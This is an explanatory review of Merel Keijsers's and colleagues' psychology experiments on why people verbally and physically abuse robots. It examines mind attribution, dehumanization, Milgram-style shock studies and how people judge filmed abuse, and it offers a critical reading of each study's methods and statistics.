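# Merel Keijsers on robot abuse and why people attribute minds to machines

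## Who Merel Keijsers is and the theory she set out to test

Merel Keijsers is a social psychologist who studies why people mistreat robots. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand she worked mostly with Christoph Bartneck, a human-robot interaction researcher there, and Friederike Eyssel, a social psychologist at Bielefeld University in Germany. Between 2018 and 2021 she and her co-authors published five papers on robot abuse, meaning verbal or physical mistreatment of a robot. The papers report experiments in which people could insult or punish a robot, studies of how people judge such treatment, and observations of abuse outside the laboratory. The behaviour seems odd because people kick and insult machines that they know cannot feel anything.

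In a much-discussed case, a man knocked over a security robot in a car park in Mountain View, California, on the evening of 19 April 2017, according to police. The robot, an egg-shaped K5 patrol machine about five feet tall and 300 pounds in weight, stood outside the offices of its maker, Knightscope. *Police Arrest Intoxicated Man After Brawling With Crime-Fighting Robot* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that the robot's alarms went off, employees held the man until police came, and the robot was back in use with a few dings. Kevin Forestieri reported in the *Mountain View Voice* that police charged the man with prowling and being drunk in public. The robot was not the victim in either charge, but one local resident saw it as one and thought the fight unfair because it had no arms.

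Abuse of robots and other artificial agents is common, including among people who are presumably sober. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier studies in which verbal abuse made up anywhere from 10% to over 40% of what people said to artificial agents. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that people in the city were kicking and sitting on Uber Eats delivery robots, and that somebody had scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one of them. In 2015, someone in the same city decapitated hitchBOT, a robot that travelled by hitchhiking.

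Keijsers came to the subject from psychology and statistics. According to her profile at John Cabot University in Rome, where she is an assistant professor of psychology, she earned a bachelor's degree from Utrecht University in 2011, two master's degrees from Utrecht in 2016 (one in social and health psychology, one in methodology and statistics) and a doctorate in social robotics from Canterbury in 2020. Her doctorate was on robot bullying. In *Wholesome Agent of Chaos* (2021), a John Cabot University interview from her first semester of teaching there, she says she "stumbled upon" the topic while looking for a PhD. She is also one of the six authors of *Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the revised second edition of a textbook that Cambridge University Press first published in 2020. In its introduction, Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues mention her newer interest in how robots influence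 the way people see themselves.

### Bullying or vandalism?

Research on robot abuse took the word "bullying" from *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, for which Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) watched people meet robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people reacted with extreme curiosity and, quite often, with aggression, which the researchers called bullying. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, explain that the word fits because the attackers seemed to want to engage with the robot socially, if nastily, whereas a vandal wants to damage property. The form of the attacks supports this. People mostly kick the robot, insult it or try to force its movements, which is how people torment a living creature. Someone who only wanted to wreck a machine could instead set fire to it, scratch it with a key or try to crash its interface.

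This reading does not quite fit what Salvini and colleagues wrote. They used "bullying" for any improper and violent behaviour "intended to cause damages or impede the robot operation", and one would expect a vandal to intend damage. Their definition does not require a social motive, which is an interpretation of what they saw.

Some attacks look much more like vandalism than bullying. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) discusses three: the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, an attack on a K5 in San Francisco in 2017 (separate from the one in Mountain View) and the destruction of hitchBOT. It argues that some such acts are political, part of wider struggles over public space and power, and that individual psychology does not explain them. The Waymo fires are a fair counterexample to the bullying account by its own test, since arson is what a vandal would do. They are weaker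 evidence about a person who stands in front of a small humanoid robot and calls it stupid.

Definitions of robot bullying and robot abuse differ in whether they require an intention to harm. Keijsers and her co-authors define bullying as physical or psychological aggression with the intention to harm or hurt the victim. In 2025, other researchers defined robot abuse more widely, as actions by users against robots that resemble the aggressive actions people take against each other. An observer can apply this wider definition without knowing what the aggressor intended. Under it, a teenager who kicks a delivery robot to see whether it tips over has abused the robot. The kick is bullying only if the teenager meant it to hurt, and that intention makes sense only if the teenager treats the robot, at some level, as a thing with feelings.

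### How a machine gains and loses protection

Keijsers's theory starts from the claim that people respond to machines socially whether they mean to or not. Clifford Nass and his collaborators argued in the 1990s that people treat computers as social actors. Nass and Byron Reeves used the name "Media Equation" for the general claim that people treat computers and other media much as they treat human beings. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reviews research that has since tested the idea on computers, AI systems and robots. Keijsers holds a strong version of it. In the 2021 interview she said that everyone, including the people who build robots, approaches them as social agents on a basic, intuitive level, and that nobody can "cancel" the response by reminding themselves that it's only a machine. A robot doesn't need to look human to have a strong social presence. Her example was the film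 robot WALL·E, whose presence comes from how he behaves.

People can treat a machine like a person without treating it as well as a person. According to *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, people feel less empathy for a robot the more mechanical it looks, abuse robots more readily than they abuse people, and generally ignore a robot's pleas for sympathy. So the Media Equation cannot fully explain how people treat robots, and a theory of robot abuse has to explain why they treat robots worse than they treat each other.

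The next step is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits such as emotions and intentions to something that is not human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors prompt it, and Keijsers and colleagues apply all three to robots:

- Knowledge about humans. If some feature of the machine brings to mind what a person knows about people, the person carries that knowledge over to the machine. In one experiment the gender of a robot's voice made no difference to how people rated it when the voice was computer-generated. When the voice was human, participants rated a robot of their own gender as more "like them".
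- The need to explain behaviour. Projecting intentions onto an erratic thing is a way of guessing what it will do next, and people do see more mind in an unpredictable robot than in a predictable one.
- The need for company. Lonelier people attributed more mind to a robot, and when experimenters made participants feel lonely, they attributed more mind to a range of other nonhuman things as well.

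A lonely person facing an erratic robot with a human voice has three separate reasons to see a mind in it, and none of them depends on whether the robot really has one.

Mind attribution, the judgement that something can think and feel, gives the thing moral standing in people's eyes. They have a reason not to hurt it, because only something that feels can suffer. There is some evidence that this applies to robots. People hesitated longer before harming a simple bug-like robot when they had read a description that gave it a personality. When a small humanoid robot protested emotionally against an order to knock over a tower it had just built, people were less likely to insist than when it stayed silent. Other results do not fit this pattern. In one study, people hesitated longer to switch off a protesting robot when it had shown no social behaviour beforehand than when it had. In another,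 participants who watched someone mistreat a small robot were, if anything, slightly more inclined to step in when the robot had shown no emotion. Keijsers and her co-authors report both sets of findings and call them inconsistent, which seems right.

The last step comes from research on violence between people. Most people want to think well of themselves, which is harder when they knowingly hurt a being that feels. Dehumanization resolves this conflict. Before an act of aggression, the aggressor comes to see the victim as slightly less able to think and feel. The victim then seems to have a weaker claim to decent treatment, so the aggressor can do harm without feeling like a bad person. This slight change is enough, and the aggressor does not have to believe that the victim is an object. How readily people dehumanize others depends on their personality and the situation. In research on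 people, a feeling of power is one of the better-established triggers.

If people perceive robots as social beings, aggression towards robots should follow the same pattern as aggression towards humans, and people who attribute less mind to a robot should abuse it more. Keijsers and Bartneck first tested this prediction in *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018).

Dehumanization is hard to test for in robot abuse because a robot has no mind to deny. Someone who dehumanizes a human victim is wrong about the victim's mind, but someone who says a robot feels nothing is right, and might insult it simply because there is nobody to offend. Both people would score low on a mind attribution questionnaire and high on abuse, so a correlation alone does not show that dehumanization explains the abuse. It also does not show which came first, since people may deny a victim's mind afterward to excuse what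 they did.

Moral typecasting theory predicts the opposite effect. It holds that people understand a moral act as involving someone who does it and someone who undergoes it. When they see deliberate harm, they look for a sufferer, and they credit the target with more mind in order to have one. Küster and Swiderska (2020) tested this account against the dehumanization account in *Seeing the mind of robots*, using picture stories, and found that harm raised the amount of mind people saw in artificial entities. This need not contradict Keijsers, because someone who kicks a robot might have guilt to get rid of, while someone looking at a picture of cruelty does not. Results from onlookers and results from aggressors are therefore not interchangeable.

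### A target worth humiliating

Keijsers saw a deeper difficulty in the theory. Attributing a mind to a robot is supposed to protect it, but bullying also requires it, because nobody can humiliate something they think is incapable of humiliation. In the 2021 interview, she asked who would bully "a desk or a lamppost". Being cruel to a robot is pointless unless it seems to think and feel, but if it does seem to, the cruelty makes the bully feel bad.

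Keijsers proposed that a robot needs a certain level of humanlikeness before anyone will abuse it at all. Once a robot is, in her words, "close enough to be bullied", the people who attribute the least thought and emotion to it tend to be the most aggressive. Humanlikeness is how much the robot looks or behaves like a person, and people looking at the same robot can still differ in how much of a mind they attribute to it.

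This is a reasonable solution, but it makes the theory harder to test. If one study found that people abuse a humanlike robot more than a boxy one, and another found that they abuse it less, both results could fit the theory, depending on where the threshold lies. Keijsers did not say in the interview where it lies. Her findings had also already suggested the pattern she was describing, so they can't count as a fresh test of it. The part of the theory that could be proved wrong is narrower. Among people who face the same reasonably humanlike robot, those who attribute less of a mind to it should abuse it more.

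### The Milgram experiment with a robot

Bartneck was already working on the same question before Keijsers began her doctorate. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's original, an experimenter told participants to teach a learner some words and give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but many participants continued to the highest voltage.

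*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes the full procedure. Twenty students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven each sat facing a robot on a table, with cables running from it to a shock console. They had to teach it 20 word combinations and raise the voltage by 15 volts after every shock, to a maximum of 450. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder. It also pleaded in a synthesized voice, using an adjusted version of Milgram's script ("My circuits cannot handle the voltage"). If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

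All twenty participants went to 450 volts. They showed compassion for the robot, but urging always got them to continue. Bartneck and his co-authors compared this with Milgram's study, where 40% went that far and the average last shock was 315 volts, and concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing people. They took this as a limit of the Media Equation.

Bartneck and Hu copied Milgram's third experiment, "Proximity", in which the learner was in the room with the participant and 40% of participants obeyed to the end. That makes 40% the right comparison for a robot on the table. The figure most people remember from Milgram, about 65%, comes from a version in which the learner sat in another room. The gap would be smaller against that figure, though twenty out of twenty would still be higher.

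The comparison is weak on the human side because Bartneck and Hu ran no human condition of their own. They compared Dutch students and university staff with Americans whom Milgram had tested some forty years earlier. Many people now know how Milgram's experiment turned out, which could push results either way. Bartneck and Hu also mention a similar study by Mel Slater and colleagues, in which 17 of 20 participants gave the maximum shock to a virtual character. That fits the idea that people show less mercy to artificial victims, but the study also had no human control group.

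The more serious problem for a theory about mind attribution is that all twenty participants went to 450 volts. The researchers measured only the voltage, so there were no differences between participants for mind attribution to explain. Bartneck and Hu suspected a ceiling effect, meaning that participants might have gone further if the console had let them, and in their next experiment they gave people a hammer and told them to kill a small crawling robot. The participants at the console were also following orders, whereas the man in Mountain View was not. An experiment to find out why someone attacks a robot unprompted has to leave people free to be kind to it.

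## Experiments in which people could insult or punish a robot

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, participants interacted online with a virtual robot, animated on a screen, and Keijsers and Bartneck counted the rude comments they made to it. Nobody ordered participants to mistreat the robot, and they could be as rude or polite as they liked, so their behavior varied, unlike that of the twenty people at the shock console.

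Keijsers and Bartneck first gave some participants a power prime, a task or role meant to make them feel powerful and so more inclined to dehumanize. They also varied how humanlike the robot was, using two versions.

Participants who attributed less mind to the robot abused it more, as the theory predicts. In the main study, this held in three of the four combinations of prime and robot, but not for participants who received no prime and interacted with the less humanlike robot.

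Unlike in research on people, the power prime did not lower mind attribution, and participants who received it abused the less humanlike robot significantly less. Humanlikeness did not predict abuse on its own. Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people dehumanize robots, but that this differs from both dehumanizing a person and failing to anthropomorphize a machine.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. If the link between low mind attribution and abuse came from the same process that operates between people, a well-established trigger of that process should have strengthened the link, but the trigger used here didn't. The results fit just as well with a simpler explanation, that some participants thought the robot couldn't be offended. The humanlikeness result also fits poorly with Keijsers's later idea that a robot must be "close enough to be bullied", although both versions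 of the robot may already have been humanlike enough.

### Cutting a robot's energy

*Teaching Robots a Lesson* (Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues, 2019) followed up by testing a possible explanation for why power had reduced abuse. Meeting a robot can make people think of threats, both practical (robots will take our jobs) and more personal (if a robot can do everything a human can, what makes humans special?). Feeling threatened can make people aggressive, and feeling powerful can make them less sensitive to threats from other groups, so the power prime may have calmed participants who would otherwise have felt threatened. To test this, Keijsers and her colleagues varied power and threat separately. They also added a physical robot in the room, because people bully each other more readily online and the earlier result might not carry over.

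Every participant watched a two-minute animated video about robots. For half of them, the video included a threat reminder, an extra twenty seconds in which the narrator mentioned worries about robots replacing workers and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about unrestricted AI.

Participants then helped a Nao, a humanoid robot a little under 60 centimetres tall, to learn to recognise emotions. There were three practice rounds and ten real ones, which went as follows:

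1. The participant saw a picture of a face with an intense but ambiguous expression. Those in the powerful role, the "teachers", decided for themselves which of five emotions it showed. Those in the compliant role, the "assistants", received the correct answer and had to accept it even if they disagreed.
2. The robot guessed the emotion aloud. The researchers had fixed in advance which faces it would get wrong. For teachers, this meant programming it to contradict whatever answer they had picked.
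3. The participant set the robot's energy supply anywhere from 0 to 100, with a slider online or a dial in the laboratory. Full energy was positive feedback and zero was the most negative. Teachers and assistants had the same freedom here.
4. The robot reacted. After an error it said something like "Ah, silly me!", and the less energy it had, the dimmer its lights and the more slurred its voice. Its speech slowed by 5% for every 20 points of missing energy.

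The punishment score was the average energy a participant allowed after wrong answers, so a lower score meant harsher punishment. Participants then filled in questionnaires about how much they thought the robot could think and feel, how powerful they had felt, and how threatening they found robots in general.

The researchers recruited 148 people for the virtual robot through Amazon's crowdworking site MTurk and kept 143 after attention checks. They recruited 82 people for the embodied robot, mainly through campus posters and student Facebook pages, and had usable data from 74. The researchers expected the harshest punishment from people who felt powerless and threatened, and the mildest from people who felt powerful and safe. They also expected people to treat the virtual robot more harshly than the embodied one, regardless of the other conditions.

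Mean energy after a wrong answer, with standard deviations in brackets, was as follows. Lower means harsher.

| | Virtual robot, online | Embodied robot, on site |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, threat reminder | 47.41 (20.88) | 50.32 (16.40) |
| Teacher, no reminder | 38.73 (22.22) | 51.88 (13.66) |
| Assistant, threat reminder | 37.50 (26.33) | 59.12 (16.98) |
| Assistant, no reminder | 43.45 (27.67) | 54.29 (13.10) |

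People were kinder to the embodied robot, by about 11 to 22 points in three of the rows but by only 3 points among teachers who had seen the threat reminder.

The prediction about power and threat mostly failed. Teachers who had not seen the threat reminder were expected to be the mildest group, but they were the second harshest towards both robots. Assistants who had seen it were the harshest towards the virtual robot, as predicted, but the mildest towards the embodied one. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that meeting a real robot reduced the negative attitudes the video had produced, and that this effect was weaker in teachers because powerful people rely more on stereotypes. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

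The reminder made online assistants about 6 points harsher and online teachers about 9 points milder. On site, it made assistants about 5 points milder and hardly affected teachers. If the groups were of roughly equal size (about 36 people per group online and 18 on site), all four shifts are less than twice their standard errors, so part of this puzzling pattern may be noise.

### How mind attribution related to punishment

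The theory predicts that people who attribute more mind to the robot will leave it more energy. The researchers expected this link to be weaker among people who felt powerful and stronger among people who felt threatened. They tested this with a regression that estimated how much the energy people left the robot changed with their mind attribution score, and allowed that relationship to differ between conditions.

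They scaled mind attribution so that its whole range was 1 and the average score was 0. The slope is therefore the change in energy from one end of the scale to the other. Few people differ by that much, so it is more useful to consider a difference of 0.2, which is roughly one standard deviation.

For assistants who had not seen the threat reminder, the slope was 39.82. One whose mind attribution score was 0.2 above average would be expected to leave the robot about 8 more points of energy (0.2 × 39.82) than one with an average score. The slope was 67.44 lower for assistants who saw the reminder and 52.86 lower for teachers who did not. For teachers who saw it, both reductions apply, but 80.64 is added back because the two effects were not additive.

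| | Slope | Effect on energy of a mind score 0.2 above average |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no reminder | 39.82 | 8.0 points more |
| Assistant, threat reminder | 39.82 − 67.44 = −27.62 | 5.5 points less |
| Teacher, no reminder | 39.82 − 52.86 = −13.04 | 2.6 points less |
| Teacher, threat reminder | 39.82 − 67.44 − 52.86 + 80.64 = 0.16 | no change |

Among assistants who had not seen the threat reminder, those who saw more mind in the robot punished it less, as predicted. Assistants who had seen the reminder punished the robot harder when they saw more mind in it. Among teachers there was little or no link.

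Keijsers and colleagues write that they replicated the relevance of mind attribution to aggression. This is true only in the weak sense that the two were linked in some participants in each experiment. In the 2018 experiment, the link held for both robots among participants who had received the power prime. In the 2019 experiment, it largely disappeared among the powerful participants. The two experiments used different primes and different measures of aggression. Their comparison groups also differed, since the 2018 group had no prime and the 2019 group were assistants, a role designed to make them feel compliant. Any of these differences could account for the change, but someone who knew only the 2018 results would not have predicted the 2019 ones.

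The effects are also statistically fragile. The p value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally treat anything below .05 as significant. The p value was .05 for the slope of 39.82 and .051 for the change that came with the teacher role. The evidence was better for the reversal under the threat reminder (.01) and for the extra term for teachers who saw the reminder (.02).

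The final model had eleven terms, though. If none of them had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below .05 would still be about 43%. The researchers also reached this model by removing nonsignificant terms from a larger one, which tends to make the remaining terms look stronger than they are. The model as a whole predicted punishment far better than chance, so it captures some real effect, but it's much less certain that the four slopes are real.

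### What the threat reminder did

Participants' own reports suggested that the power prime worked. Teachers said they felt more powerful than assistants did, with an average of .87 against .77 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had seen the extra twenty seconds meant to remind them of the threat reported no more fear of robots than people who hadn't, even though the two groups behaved differently.

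For this reason, Keijsers and colleagues stopped calling it a threat manipulation and do not attribute the change in behaviour to feelings of threat. They consider several explanations. The video may have been too abstract, since earlier studies that made people feel threatened had shown robots outperforming humans or refusing their commands. A small Nao with a child's voice is also unlikely to take over the workforce. The questionnaire asked about direct threats to human safety, so it may have missed mild unease. The video may instead have made people think of something else, such as authority or scientific thinking, though the researchers find this improbable.

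They also offer a reason for the reversed slope. People who feel threatened by someone tend to see less mind in that person. The stereotypical threat from robots, however, depends on them becoming more intelligent. If you fear robots taking over, a robot that seems to have a mind is more worrying than one that doesn't, and you may punish it more.

This explanation makes sense for thinking, but a capacity to feel would not help a robot overthrow people. The ten-item questionnaire covered both thinking and feeling, and the analysis combined them into a single score. Other research on mind attribution separates them. Küster and Swiderska, for instance, distinguish agency, the capacity to intend and act, from experience, the capacity to feel and sense. Separate scores could have tested the explanation. If it is right, people who had seen the threat reminder should have punished a robot more harshly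 when they credited it with thought, but crediting it with feelings should not have made them harsher.

### Embodied robot or different people?

The gap between the virtual and the embodied robot is the clearest difference in the data, averaging about 12 points. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two robots. The people who met the virtual robot were MTurk workers who took part online for about a dollar. Nearly all lived in the United States, and their average age was 40. Those who met the embodied robot came to a laboratory in New Zealand, mostly recruited through campus advertising, and received a ten-dollar shopping voucher. Their average age was about 28, based on the roughly three quarters who later reported it.

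Keijsers and colleagues treat embodiment as an experimental factor and assume that it caused the differences they found. That assumption is sound for power and the threat reminder, but not for embodiment. The gap between in-person and online participants could come from the robot's physical presence, but it could equally come from being a student, being in a university building, or having travelled to take part. The researchers found that age and gender made no difference to punishment among the online participants, but they couldn't check this for the in-person participants.

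The robots may also have seemed different in size, because the virtual Nao stood in a furnished room that could have made it look as tall as a person. The online participants varied far more in how they punished. Some of the unexpected interactions between embodiment and the threat reminder may therefore reflect how two different populations reacted to the same video. Settling this would require recruiting one group of people and randomly assigning them to the two robots.

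### Punishment or marking?

Reducing a robot's energy after it makes a mistake is quite different from kicking it in a car park. The researchers had asked participants to give feedback, and a low setting told the robot that it was wrong. Someone who set the dial to 20 might have been venting hostility or just being a strict teacher. Keijsers and colleagues accept this, writing that abuse also involves a power imbalance, an intention to hurt or humiliate and a lack of sufficient provocation, and that their results cannot be generalised directly to it. They argue that differences between conditions still show how justified people felt in being aggressive.

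Differences between conditions can also come from how people judge errors. In *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Bagchi (2023) had 64 participants punish and reward an embodied robot on two tasks. Participants punished the robot significantly less when it was recognising emotions than when it was solving equations. Its apparent gender made no significant difference to punishment or mind attribution, but with so few participants, the study would probably have detected only a fairly large difference.

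The task may have had an effect because a robot that deals with feelings seems more likely to have them. A more mundane explanation is that a wrong guess about a face can be reasonable in a way that a wrong sum is not. If so, people were judging the answer, and we can learn little from their leniency about how they regarded the robot.

In the earlier experiment, some of the apparent effect of power could be an effect of confidence. The faces were deliberately ambiguous, and participants in both roles complained afterwards that the emotions were not obvious and said they could see why the robot had guessed as it did. Teachers had chosen an answer themselves before the robot contradicted them, whereas assistants had only been given one. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the pictures beforehand and that teachers may have been surer of the correct answer.

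The rude comments in the 2018 experiment are a better measure in this respect, because an insult is hard to see as neutral feedback.

### Which came first?

The researchers measured mind attribution and did not manipulate it, so the slopes cannot establish cause and effect. The order of events makes this problem worse than usual, because participants rated the robot's mind after thirteen rounds of deciding how much energy it should have, and those decisions had changed how it behaved. Participants who kept the energy at 20 were therefore rating a dim robot that slurred its words and spoke 20% more slowly than it would have at full power, while those who kept it at 100 were rating a bright and fluent one.

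A robot that slurs its words may seem less capable of thought. Harsh punishment would then lower mind attribution and produce the positive slope seen among assistants who had not watched the threat reminder, even if no one had dehumanized the robot in order to punish it. The same slope would appear if assistants played down the robot's mind afterwards to excuse punishing it.

Punishing the robot could also have led people to see more mind in it. Küster and Swiderska showed 253 people a picture of a human or robotic figure with either a taser or a flower held out towards it. In half of the pictures, the figure had a burn on its face. Participants attributed more mind to the burned figures, and the pain they perceived and the empathy they expressed statistically mediated this effect. Whether the object was a taser or a flower had no direct effect on how much mind they saw. The Nao also showed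 something like visible harm, fading each time a participant cut its energy. If people respond to harm they have caused as they respond to harm in a picture, the harshest punishers would have seen the most mind. That would produce a negative slope like the one among assistants who had seen the threat reminder.

So both the positive and the negative slope could arise without mind attribution affecting punishment. Reverse causation doesn't explain why twenty seconds of video would reverse the slope, but neither does the original theory, which predicted that threat would strengthen the protective link.

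Researchers need to change how much mind people see in a robot before anyone harms it, and better questionnaires would not do that. The power prime, their best tool from research on human aggression, had by then failed twice. For *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues manipulated mind attribution directly.

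## Experiments on how people judge robot abuse

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, published the year before *Pay Them No Mind*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) asked people to judge filmed abuse instead of committing it. Judgements are easier to study because ethics boards dislike experiments in which participants have to be cruel, people tend to behave well when they know a researcher is watching, and sophisticated robots are expensive to break. Using film also let the researchers compare a robot victim with a human one, which Bartneck's version of the Milgram experiment had not done.

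### The same abuse with two victims

In June 2019, the video company Corridor Digital published a film in which people torment Atlas, a humanoid robot, until it turns on them. It looked like footage from Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, but the robot was an animation laid over the movements of an actor in a tracksuit. Corridor Digital gave the researchers both versions, so they had footage of a person and a robot receiving almost identical treatment.

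They cut each version into 16 clips. Fourteen showed abuse, ranging from insults ("You are completely useless!") to kicks and a shooting. In the other two, the victim fought back. They recruited 166 people through MTurk and showed each person either the human or the robot version, with the two fighting-back clips last. Participants rated how violent and abusive each act was, how far the attacker intended harm, and how acceptable the act was on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Bartneck and Keijsers removed 39 people who found the footage unrealistic or had seen it before, which left 127.

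Mean acceptability was as follows, with standard deviations in brackets. Higher means more acceptable.

| | Human version | Robot version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the victim | 2.40 (0.49) | 2.53 (0.80) | .275 |
| The victim fighting back | 3.74 (1.45) | 2.99 (1.33) | .003 |

Participants rated the abuse between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon" whether the victim was a human or a robot. They judged the robot's violent response to the abuse more harshly than the human's.

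1News' *Canterbury University study into robot mistreatment reveals key to better programming* (2020) reported that people have "just as strong a reaction" to the abuse of a robot as to the abuse of a human. Keijsers told the programme that the clips made her "slightly uneasy which is funny, I know I should know better". Bartneck said the reaction makes no rational sense, because a robot has no pain, dignity or feelings and does not know what bullying is.

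The study does not show that the reactions were equally strong. A p value of .275 means only that the researchers could not rule out chance as the source of the gap. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 points harsher on abuse of the robot to nearly 0.4 points more lenient. A difference at the lenient end would be about half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect. To show that the reactions were practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would still be negligible and then show that the real one was smaller.

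The people whom Bartneck and Keijsers excluded were less inclined to anthropomorphize than those they kept, so they may have been the least bothered by cruelty to a robot. When everyone was included, the gap grew, with scores of 2.61 for the robot and 2.41 for the human (p = .076). Bartneck and Keijsers argue that including people who did not believe the footage would have caused a worse bias. That is a fair defence, but the result still depends somewhat on who is included.

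Each participant also rated only one victim, so "unacceptable" might have meant "a rotten thing to do to a machine" to someone watching the robot and "assault" to someone watching the man. The scale measured moral approval, not distress. Keijsers and colleagues later cited a brain-imaging study in which participants reported equal empathy for a mistreated robot and a mistreated human, although a brain area associated with empathy and emotional distress responded more strongly to the human.

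### Why condemn it at all?

Bartneck and Keijsers considered two reasons why people might condemn abuse of a robot as they would abuse of a person. People might see the robot as humanlike, or they might think bullying is wrong whatever the target, because of what it expresses about the bully. Bartneck and Keijsers favoured the first explanation because participants did distinguish between human and robot in the clips where the victim fought back.

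This argument doesn't work because the victims in those clips are human in both versions, and only the attacker changes. Someone could believe both that cruelty always reflects badly on a person and that machines must never hit people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the victim's mind, which could have helped settle the question, but the paper reports only that the questionnaire was reliable.

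Later studies by other researchers found signs of both reasons. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. Whether people extended moral concern to the robot depended on how humanlike it was, while their moral outlook shaped how they reasoned about it. Less progressive participants tended to judge the character of the people involved. Some participants in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* also shifted from considering what the robot might be experiencing to asking what sort of person would do this.

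### The robot that hits back

Bartneck and Keijsers had expected people to judge the two victims' reactive aggression alike. To find out why they didn't, they ran a mediation analysis, which examines whether one thing affects another by way of a third. They proposed that a robot's violence seems less acceptable because it seems more abusive. The analysis had three steps:

1. Acceptability was 0.74 points lower when the robot fought back than when the human did.
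2. Participants rated the same acts 1.08 points more abusive when the robot committed them.
3. With both factors in one regression, each extra point of abusiveness went with a drop of 0.51 points in acceptability. Among people who found the violence equally abusive, the robot's was only 0.19 points less acceptable, which was no longer significant (p = .393).

Perceived abusiveness accounts for about three quarters of the 0.74-point gap (1.08 × 0.51 = 0.55). The word "predominately" in the paper's abstract fits this result better than the claim in its discussion that the gap is "entirely due" to perceived abusiveness.

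The analysis explains less than it seems to, because participants answered the questions about abusiveness and acceptability together after each clip, and calling an act abusive nearly amounts to calling it wrong. It doesn't explain why the same punch looks more abusive when a robot throws it.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may grant robots protection from harm but not a right to defend themselves. They compare this with interviews in which slightly more than half of 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt a humanoid robot by locking it away or crushing it, while fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it. Many people view animals similarly. Alternatively, people may expect robots to be more rational than humans and so forgive them less for lashing out. A robot that fights back may also remind people of films about robot uprisings. The experiment can't separate these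 explanations.

### Telling people that a robot has a mind

In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues kept the robot the same and changed what people believed about it, whereas the video study had changed the victim's whole body. They distinguished explicit mind attribution, a considered judgement that a robot can think and feel, from implicit mind attribution, a quick automatic response to cues such as a show of distress. The two can differ. Researchers who scanned people's brains during a game found similar activity in areas involved in thinking about other minds whether the opponent was a human or a robot, but participants still rated the human and a humanlike robot as more intelligent than a plainly functional one.

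In the first experiment, 193 MTurk workers read a short story about someone mistreating a robot. Keijsers and colleagues varied explicit mind attribution by writing two introductions. One described a robot with its own personality, which was proud of its past demonstrations and got upset when people treated it badly. The other described a robot with similar abilities that was only programmed to appear social and felt nothing. They varied implicit mind attribution by having the robot respond to the mistreatment emotionally, respond without emotion or not respond at all. In each story, the person either played with the robot's energy supply, insulted it, refused to share money with it or switched it off against its wishes. The type of mistreatment made no significant difference.

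Participants then answered five questions about how wrong the treatment was, including whether they would step in. Average condemnation on the seven-point scale was:

| | No response | Unemotional response | Emotional response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot without a mind | 2.71 | 3.01 | 3.16 |
| Robot with a mind | 3.02 | 3.39 | 3.42 |

Overall, condemnation averaged 3.27 for the robot with a mind and 2.96 for the one without (p = .035). The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, even the most disapproving group averaged below the midpoint of 4.

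The robot's response had a barely significant overall effect (p = .049), and no two of the three responses differed significantly. The largest gap was between an emotional response and none (p = .056). An unemotional response seems to have worked nearly as well as an emotional one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that displays of feeling trigger an automatic sense of a mind. Any protest might still trigger that sense, because it implies that the robot is aware of its surroundings. But participants may simply have disapproved of someone continuing after a clear request to stop. Keijsers and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had not measured how much mind people saw in the robot, and they call this part inconclusive.

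The result for the introductions is clearer, but it could have a simple explanation. Half the participants read that mistreatment upset the robot, then answered questions about whether mistreating it was wrong. They could have accepted that the robot in the story was upset without believing that mistreatment upsets any real robot.

### Vector and the condescending review

The second experiment used a real robot called Vector, a palm-sized toy that drives around by itself, chirps, and makes expressions with its eyes. Keijsers and colleagues first tested expanded versions of the two introductions on 51 people, who rated how capable Vector was of various thoughts and feelings. On a five-point scale, Vector scored 2.64 when introduced as having a mind and 1.90 when introduced as not having one. The introduction worked, but most people were still far from convinced that Vector had a mind.

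Sixty-seven people, recruited on campus, read one of the introductions and spent ten minutes with Vector. They had to try a list of commands and actions. Some made the robot act pleased, such as asking for a fist bump. Others made it act upset: calling it a bad robot, holding it in the air, and turning it upside down and shaking it violently. Afterwards they rated how wrong it would be to do the unpleasant things repeatedly. Condemnation averaged 3.98 out of 5 among those who had read that Vector had a mind and 3.57 among the others (p = .042). The difference is about half a standard deviation, a larger effect than in the first experiment.

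The researchers also wanted to see whether people would humiliate Vector themselves. Before answering the questions about mistreatment, each participant chose one of four product reviews to display beside the robot at the laboratory's open day. The reviews came in two pairs, and one review in each pair was condescending. In one pair, the condescending review praised Vector for knowing his place and never pretending to be more than plastic and metal, and called him a silly little robot whose only purpose was entertainment. The other review called him reasonably good, predicted that updates would make him great and complained that he couldn't travel far.

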